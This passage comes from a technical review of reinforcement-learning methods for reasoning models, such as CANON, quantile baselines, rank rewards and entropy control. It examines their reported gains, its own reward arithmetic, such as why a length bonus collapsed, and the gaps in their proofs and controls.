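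Choosing a schedule by its test results exaggerates the method's benefit. Chen and colleagues tried four schedules per model but print no scores for the two that raised $\mu$ instead of lowering it. If all four schedules were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average exceed the true value by about one standard deviation.

Using the accuracy schedule everywhere is one way around this problem, because it beat Dr. GRPO on both tasks in all three models. The gains were 1.3, 0.4 and 0.1 points in mathematics, and 2.1, 4.2 and 2.8 points in logic. The mathematics gains on the two weaker models are too small to distinguish from noise. The logic gains are larger, but each comes from a single run on the test whose scores varied most between similar runs.

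Two other schedules, borrowed from methods for adjusting learning rates, also lowered $\mu$ from 1 to 0.4 on the 7B model. They scored 55.1 and 56.3 percent in mathematics, and 24.6 and 24.1 percent on the logic puzzles, where both did worse than Dr. GRPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that these schedules kept $\mu$ low for too little of the later training. Chance would explain equally well a difference of about five points in logic between schedules with the same range.

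### Splitting responses by length

When Chen and colleagues split responses by length instead of entropy, setting $\mu=1$ shortened the 7B model's mathematics answers from 1,522 tokens to 1,008, while accuracy went from 55.7 to 55.3 percent. They had not built in a preference for short answers. The shorter half must usually have been more accurate, so the correctness scores favoured them. The same model scored 29.5 percent in logic, the highest of any 7B run. With $\mu=0$, responses grew to 2,176 tokens and accuracy was again 55.3 percent.

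To shorten answers further, they set $\mu$ to ½ and reduced the weight $\alpha$ on the rewards of the longer half. They compared this version with a hard limit on length and with two published length rewards, one added to the correctness reward and one multiplied by it. All these runs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the unnormalised advantages of Dr. GRPO and a training limit of at most 3,072 tokens.

| Training | Mathematics | Tokens |
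|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 56.6 | 1,115 |
| Shorter length limit | 55.7 | 855 |
| Additive length reward | 56.2 | 869 |
| Multiplicative length reward | 53.9 | 710 |
| CANON, α = 0.96 | 56.2 | 822 |
| CANON, α = 0.88 | 53.6 | 577 |

At $\alpha=0.96$, CANON used 26 percent fewer tokens than Dr. GRPO and was 0.4 points less accurate. It matched the accuracy of the additive length reward with only 5 percent fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the additive reward solved 31.7 percent of the problems with 1,190 tokens per response, while the CANON model solved 29.7 percent with 1,216. CANON compares better at $\alpha=0.88$, where it used 19 percent fewer tokens than the multiplicative reward and was 0.3 points less accurate.

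Chen and colleagues also report that CANON achieves 2.63 times the performance of Dr. GRPO at a low token budget and uses 45.5 percent fewer tokens at equal performance. They obtained these figures by cutting off finished responses at various lengths and scoring what was left. Training with Dr. GRPO did not encourage short responses, so its responses had often not reached an answer by the cutoff. The figures do not measure CANON's advantage over other ways of shortening responses.

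Lowering $\alpha$ reduced accuracy gradually, but the loss was still considerable at low settings. The model scored 52.0 percent with 421 tokens per response at 0.8, 49.5 percent with 318 tokens at 0.7, and 44.5 percent with 199 tokens at 0.5.

### How an additive length reward collapsed

The additive reward behaved very differently. When Chen and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.004 to 0.005, accuracy fell from 54.8 to 22.5 percent, well below the untrained model's 35.8. The reward is

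$$R'=R+c\left(\frac{\bar\ell}{\ell}-1\right),$$

where $c$ is the coefficient, $\ell$ the length of the response and $\bar\ell$ the average length in its group. The next table shows the added term for a group that averages 1,000 tokens.

| Response length | Added reward, c = 0.004 | Added reward, c = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.396 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
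| 3,000 | −0.003 | −0.003 |

The term is tiny for responses of ordinary length, compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty for a long response is at most $c$. But the length is in the denominator, so the bonus grows rapidly as a response gets very short. At $c=0.005$, a ten-token response gets a bonus about half as large as the reward for a correct answer.

The printed formula has no condition on correctness, so wrong answers also received the bonus, unless the code differs from the paper. Suppose that one of 16 responses is a wrong answer of 10 tokens and the other 15 have about 1,066 tokens each, so the group average is 1,000 tokens. If two of the long responses are correct, the mean reward is about 0.16, and Dr. GRPO gives the 10-token answer an advantage of 0.34. Training would then make this wrong answer more likely. At $c=0.005$ this happens in groups with up to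 seven correct answers, and at $c=0.004$ with up to five.

This calculation suggests a cause for the collapse, though Chen and colleagues did not test it. Once the policy occasionally writes an extremely short answer, training can reinforce such answers and make them more frequent. Correct guesses could have had the same effect, since a lucky 10-token guess earns almost 1.5, so a version of the reward restricted to correct answers might have collapsed too. Chen and colleagues report no collapse with the multiplicative reward, which gives every wrong answer 0 and at most doubles the gap between right and wrong answers.

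The exact threshold may be partly due to chance. At $c=0.004$ a 10-token response earns 80 percent as much as at 0.005, so the formula does not change abruptly between the two values. With one run at each coefficient, the difference may depend on whether the policy happened to write very short answers early enough for training to reinforce them.

The collapse also shows that a length term can do severe damage even without division by the standard deviation. Without that division, the coefficient does not cancel out in all-wrong groups. For four wrong answers of 800 to 1,400 tokens, the additive reward at $c=0.005$ separates the shortest from the longest by only 0.003, compared with 2.68 for a linear penalty under GRPO. The collapse probably came from the shape of the bonus, which becomes strong only for extremely short responses.

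### Older models and missing replications

By December 2026 no other team appeared to have published a replication of these experiments or a comparison that used CANON as a baseline. *Consensus as Privileged Context* uses the name CANON for a different method, which trains a model on its own most common answers, and its results are not evidence about splitting groups by a metric. Chen and colleagues did add several checks in the version they published at ICLR 2026, including the entropy baselines, the results for individual schedules, and the mathematics and logic scores at different values of $\mu$.

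The three models date from 2024 and began with modest mathematical ability. Qwen3-1.7B, the small reasoning model that Lee and colleagues used, scored 88.8 percent on MATH-500 before they trained it, higher than the 87.0 percent that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached with CANON and $\mu=1$. A model that already reasons at length may show a different relation between entropy and correctness, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. Work on entropy still relies on the older models. *MGE-PO* (October 2026) reports gains on three Qwen2.5 models and notes that its single-run comparisons still need a control with shuffled entropy values. CANON's random split is a control of this kind.

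Results for one model size don't reliably predict results for another. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several entropy methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no ranking that held across sizes and measures. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy on the smaller model, but on the larger one its MATH-500 score fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000. Responses ran to the token limit and nearly all answers were wrong, so most updates gave the model no signal it could use to recover.

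Clip-Cov looked sound in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, but their schedules for $\mu$ cover only 150 steps, so their runs were probably too short to reveal a late collapse in any of the methods. The two papers may count steps differently, though. CANON would be no better able to recover from such a collapse, because all its advantages are zero when every answer in a group is wrong.

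## Ranks, quantiles and two-sided entropy control

CANON uses correctness to choose between the higher and lower halves of a metric. Other teams have tried to avoid a fixed direction by changing the baseline, replacing scores with ranks, or raising entropy in some cases and lowering it in others. These methods rely less on a single assumption about what is good, but each still depends on choices people make before training.

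### A quantile in place of the group mean

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, replaced the group mean in GRPO's formula with a quantile. Their method, QAE, which Wu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, computes

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-Q_K}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The baseline $Q_K$ is the lowest reward for which at least a fraction $K$ of the responses have that reward or less. When rewards are 0 or 1, the baseline is 0 if the success rate is at most $1-K$, and 1 otherwise. With the default $K=0.4$, the baseline changes from 0 to 1 when the success rate rises above 60 percent.

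| Correct answers | Answer | GRPO | QAE, K = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Correct | 1.73 | 2.31 |
| | Wrong | −0.58 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 | Correct | 0.58 | 0 |
| | Wrong | −1.73 | −2.31 |

Training reinforces the two successes on the harder problem and penalises the two failures on the easier one. The other six responses to each problem have zero advantage, as did about 80 percent of responses in the experiments.

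Wu and colleagues wanted to prevent entropy from both collapsing and rising too far. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, which raises the upper clipping limit to prevent a collapse. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, mostly because of responses with negative advantages, and accuracy later stopped improving. Their method, QAE, removes negative advantages on hard problems.

Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that QAE's baseline keeps entropy as low as any baseline can on hard problems and as high as any can on easy ones. The proof treats each complete response as a single choice with its own adjustable score. It uses a formula for the change in entropy that holds only when advantages average zero under the policy, and QAE's do not. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so the choice of baseline cannot affect entropy through the average update. In the table,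 the gap between correct and wrong answers is therefore 2.31 under both methods. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) likewise classifies quantile baselines without the division as following the ordinary Pass@1 gradient. QAE's effect must therefore come from clipping and from the randomness of individual updates. Although the proof does not support the effect that Wu and colleagues intended, Hao and colleagues' experiments with only correct or only wrong answers do.

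QAE raised Pass@1 in ten of twelve comparisons, by 2.4 points on average over all twelve. The comparisons covered three competition benchmarks, with three DAPO-based methods on Qwen3-8B-Base and one other algorithm on a 30-billion-parameter model. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 39.7 percent with DAPO to 48.2 percent, while Pass@16 barely changed. Changing only DAPO's upper clipping limit had moved accuracy on that benchmark by about eight points, so the size of the gain may depend on how well the baseline was tuned.

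The designer still chooses $K$. Wu and colleagues recommend training once without QAE, then setting $K=0.6$ if entropy in that run is low and $K=0.4$ if it is high. At $K=0.8$, entropy and response length grew and training became volatile. At $K=0.2$, training was stable, but the model explored little and accuracy improved only slightly.

### Ranks in place of scores

QAE still has nothing to learn from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use ranks to obtain a signal from such groups. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), adds a small bonus to the correctness reward:

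$$R'_i=R_i+\tau\tanh\Big(\frac{r_{\max}}{r_i}-1\Big),\qquad \tau=0.1,$$

where $r_i$ is the response's rank, 1 is best and $r_{\max}$ is the lowest rank in the group.

Correct answers always rank above wrong ones. Correct answers are grouped by length into bins of 2,048 tokens, and shorter bins rank higher. A ranking model orders the correct answers within each bin, and it also orders all the wrong answers. Niu and colleagues trained this model mainly on the preferences of an ordinary reward model, and used a stronger language model's judgement where the reward model contradicted the checker. The length bins therefore reintroduce a fixed preference for brevity, and the ranking model can reintroduce any preference for style.

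Suppose four correct answers have 1,500, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 tokens. They fall into different bins, so length alone determines their ranks. Their bonuses are 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.23, 0.63, −0.51 and −1.35. As with length penalties, the coefficient $\tau$ cancels out, so a smaller value would give the same advantages. RLRR then raises any correct answer's advantage that is below −0.001 to −0.001, so the two longer answers are hardly penalised. It also lowers any wrong answer's advantage that is above 0.001 to 0.001.

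On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, RLRR averaged 55.4 percent over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for GRPO, and used 7 percent fewer tokens. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RLRR scored 65.9 percent and GRPO scored 62.9. On two sets of logic puzzles, the Llama model averaged 64.8 percent after training with RLRR, 63.3 with DAPO and 54.3 with GRPO.

Most of RLRR's gain over GRPO does not depend on ranking equally correct answers well. In a test on four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3 percent and RLRR 38.0. When Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered the answers at random, the model still scored 37.5 percent.

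The limits on advantages probably explain this. With the limits applied, the advantages in an all-correct group of four average 0.47, however the answers are ordered. In an all-wrong group they average −0.47. Training therefore reinforces correct answers and penalises wrong ones in groups where GRPO would provide no learning signal. Such groups become rarer as group size increases, and RLRR's lead over GRPO also fell, from 1.0 points with eight responses per prompt to zero with sixteen, where both methods scored 55.4 percent.

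The preference for brevity had only a small effect. Removing it raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 47.1 to 47.2 percent and average response length from 6,013 to 6,317 tokens. Narrower bins strengthen the preference. With 512-token bins, accuracy on eight benchmarks was 54.8 percent, compared with 55.6 percent without any length rule.

For tasks without a checker, RLRR uses only each response's rank, scaled from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. This prevents an extreme score from dominating the group, but the ranking still depends on the reward model. When Niu and colleagues tried this on writing tasks with two existing reward models, average scores were 0.8 and 1.6 points higher than with training on the raw scores.

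### More exploration after repeated failure

In *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to raise entropy on hard problems and lower it again once the model finds solutions. Their method, UEC-RL, explores further when the first five responses to a problem are all wrong. It does not measure entropy to decide when to act.

The model then writes 20 more responses at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. For example, probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent for four tokens would become about 54, 22, 12 and 12 percent. Training uses only the correct responses from this extra set. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time fails all five initial attempts in 77 percent of cases. Even if the higher temperature did not change its success rate, at least one of the 20 extra responses would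 be correct 64 percent of the time.

To bring entropy back down, UEC-RL stores only successful responses with an advantage above 1 and trains on them again every five steps. Under GRPO, a correct answer has an advantage above 1 only if fewer than half the answers in its group are correct, so this replay also favours hard problems.

Replaying a successful response can lower entropy once the response has become common. While the response is still rare, reinforcing it can raise entropy even after its probability has started to grow, as when a token goes from 10 to 20 percent in the example above. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' argument that replay must lower entropy once training has made the response more likely. In their experiments, a larger store of responses did lower entropy. Removing replay let entropy grow and reduced accuracy by 5.9 points, while removing the extra exploration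 reduced accuracy by 5.0 points.

UEC-RL averaged 53.6 percent on seven text benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 50.3 for GRPO and 52.2 for GRPO with the entropy bonus. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, a vision-language model scored 55.4 percent with UEC-RL and 50.8 with GRPO. The 37.9 percent relative improvement over GRPO in the paper's abstract is based on the two methods' gains over the untrained model. Relative to GRPO's accuracy, the improvement is 9 percent.

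Each result comes from a single training run, and Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark. They acknowledge that the temperature and replay store size need tuning for each task. In their experience, the best entropy was often around 0.5, but no part of the algorithm measures entropy and steers it towards that value.

### An entropy band for each batch

Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization*, do measure entropy. (They are not the team behind the entropy bonus.) Their method, GEPO, estimates the entropy of each group from the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. It then weakens some of GRPO's advantages:

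$$A'_i=\begin{cases}0.5\,A_i & \text{if } A_i>0 \text{ and the group's entropy is below } H_{\text{low}},\\ 0.2\,A_i & \text{if } A_i<0 \text{ and the group's entropy is above } H_{\text{high}},\\ A_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In a low-entropy group with six of eight answers correct, the advantage of each correct answer falls from 0.58 to 0.29. In a high-entropy group with two of eight correct, the penalty on each wrong answer shrinks from −0.58 to −0.12. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) explains that positive advantages lower entropy and negative advantages raise it, so the first change slows the fall of entropy in confident groups and the second slows its rise in uncertain ones. QAE makes a similar adjustment, but it uses the success rate to choose whether to adjust correct or wrong answers, and it sets their advantages to zero.

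GEPO computes its thresholds from the training data, setting $H_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2 standard deviations below the average group entropy and $H_{\text{high}}$ at 0.3 above it, and smooths both over time. If group entropies were normally distributed, this band would contain only about 20 percent of groups, so GEPO would change advantages in most of the others. The thresholds also follow any lasting rise or fall in average entropy, moving halfway to a new level in about 70 steps, so GEPO has no fixed target for entropy. *STARE* (2026) uses a preset target, strengthening updates that raise entropy only while the batch's average entropy is below it and running ordinary GRPO otherwise.

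Cheng and colleagues justify GEPO with a theorem that limits how far GRPO's advantages can be distorted in groups of different entropy. The limit depends on the distance between the policy and a uniform choice among all possible responses. For a 1,000-token response, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an entropy of 0.6 per token, the theorem bounds this distance by 74. The distance cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit for realistic responses.

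The experimental evidence for GEPO is stronger. Cheng and colleagues trained on a mixture of tasks, including mathematics, physics, chemistry and instruction following, and tested on 13 benchmarks. Intern-S1-mini averaged 54.2 percent accuracy with GEPO and 51.5 percent with GRPO. On Qwen3.5-9B the difference was smaller, 71.2 against 70.7 percent, but these scores come from each method's best checkpoint. Around step 170, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from about 85 to 40 percent, while the GEPO run remained stable.

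The designer still has to choose the scaling factors and the width of the band. Cheng and colleagues weaken advantages less in low-entropy groups because they found that strong intervention there could cause response length to collapse. With equal factors on both sides, average accuracy on Intern-S1-mini fell to 53.0 percent.

A term whose sign depends on correctness can still favour high or low entropy. *MGE-PO* gives correct answers a bonus that is larger when the model is confident, and wrong answers a penalty that is larger when it is uncertain. Among equally correct answers, training therefore always favours the more confident one.

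### Labelling responses as reasoning or memorisation

Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, aim to encourage variety only when it comes from reasoning. Their method, DiRL, uses the model's activations to decide which responses to encourage. Before training, they run the model on one set of prompts that mostly requires reasoning and another that mostly requires recall. The difference between the two sets' average activations at the end of the prompts gives a direction $k$. The prompts come from existing benchmarks, and GPT-4o sorted the MATH problems into reasoning and recall.

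During training, DiRL averages the activations over each response and multiplies the result by $k$. It labels the response as reasoning if the product is positive and as memorisation otherwise. It then estimates how the response would change the model, and computes a novelty score

$$\nu_i=\sqrt{1-\sum_j w_{ij}S_{ij}^2},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the estimated updates from responses $i$ and $j$, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are larger for correct responses. The comparison is always with responses labelled as reasoning. If the weights sum to 1, a response with a similarity of 0.9 to all the others scores 0.44, and one with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.80.

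DiRL rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 within each label. It then adds $\lambda\nu_i$ to the reward of a response labelled as reasoning and subtracts it from the reward of one labelled as memorisation. The estimated updates affect only the size of this change, because the activations determine its sign.

This term can outweigh correctness. The original reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Xia and colleagues give 1.5 as their default for $\lambda$, so the most novel wrong answer labelled as reasoning can earn $-1+1.5=0.5$, while a correct answer labelled as memorisation can earn $1-1.5=-0.5$. An appendix lists $\lambda=1$, which would make both rewards 0.

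The label is also uncertain. Xia and colleagues place the boundary between reasoning and recall at zero, but the difference between two averages gives a direction without determining where the boundary should be. If reasoning prompts averaged 5 along $k$ and recall prompts averaged 3, a boundary at zero would label nearly everything as reasoning. Xia and colleagues also derive $k$ from prompts but apply it to responses.

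In the paper's own checks, $k$ was stable. Recomputing it during training gave a direction less than 6 degrees from the original, and the original still separated reasoning examples from recall examples with about 92 percent accuracy on the smaller model and over 84 percent on the larger one. These checks do not show whether a response labelled as memorisation was recalled. After training with DiRL, 60 percent of the smaller model's responses to AIME 2025 still had that label, but only 7.3 percent of its answers were correct, so most of the labelled responses cannot have been correct solutions recalled from memory.

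DiRL nevertheless improved accuracy on every benchmark that Xia and colleagues tested. The table gives Pass@1 in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base. G²RL, an earlier method, rewards novel updates without labelling them.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.4 | 53.0 | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| G²RL | 79.3 | 54.1 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| DiRL | 83.0 | 61.0 | 19.6 | 18.3 |

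DiRL also scored 93 percent on a version of GSM8K with altered names and numbers, compared with 80 percent for G²RL. This is evidence against simple recall of the original problems. Accuracy fell when Xia and colleagues stopped using the labels to choose comparison responses, or stopped giving the two labels opposite signs. But they did not test a random direction in place of $k$. Random ordering produced most of RLRR's gain, so a similar control would be needed to show that DiRL's improvement depends on separating reasoning from memorisation.

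### What a person still chooses

| Method | What is compared | What sets the sign | What a person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAE | Each reward with a baseline of 0 or 1 | Correctness | The quantile K |
| RLRR | Ranks within a group | Correctness, then length and a ranking model | τ, the length bins and the ranking model's training data |
| UEC-RL | Rewards within a group, with extra attempts if the first five fail | Correctness | The temperature and the size of the replay store |
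| GEPO | Rewards within a group, and the group's entropy with a moving band | Correctness; entropy only weakens one side | The width of the band and two scaling factors |
| DiRL | Activations with a fixed direction, and estimated updates with one another | Correctness and the reasoning label | The example prompts and λ |
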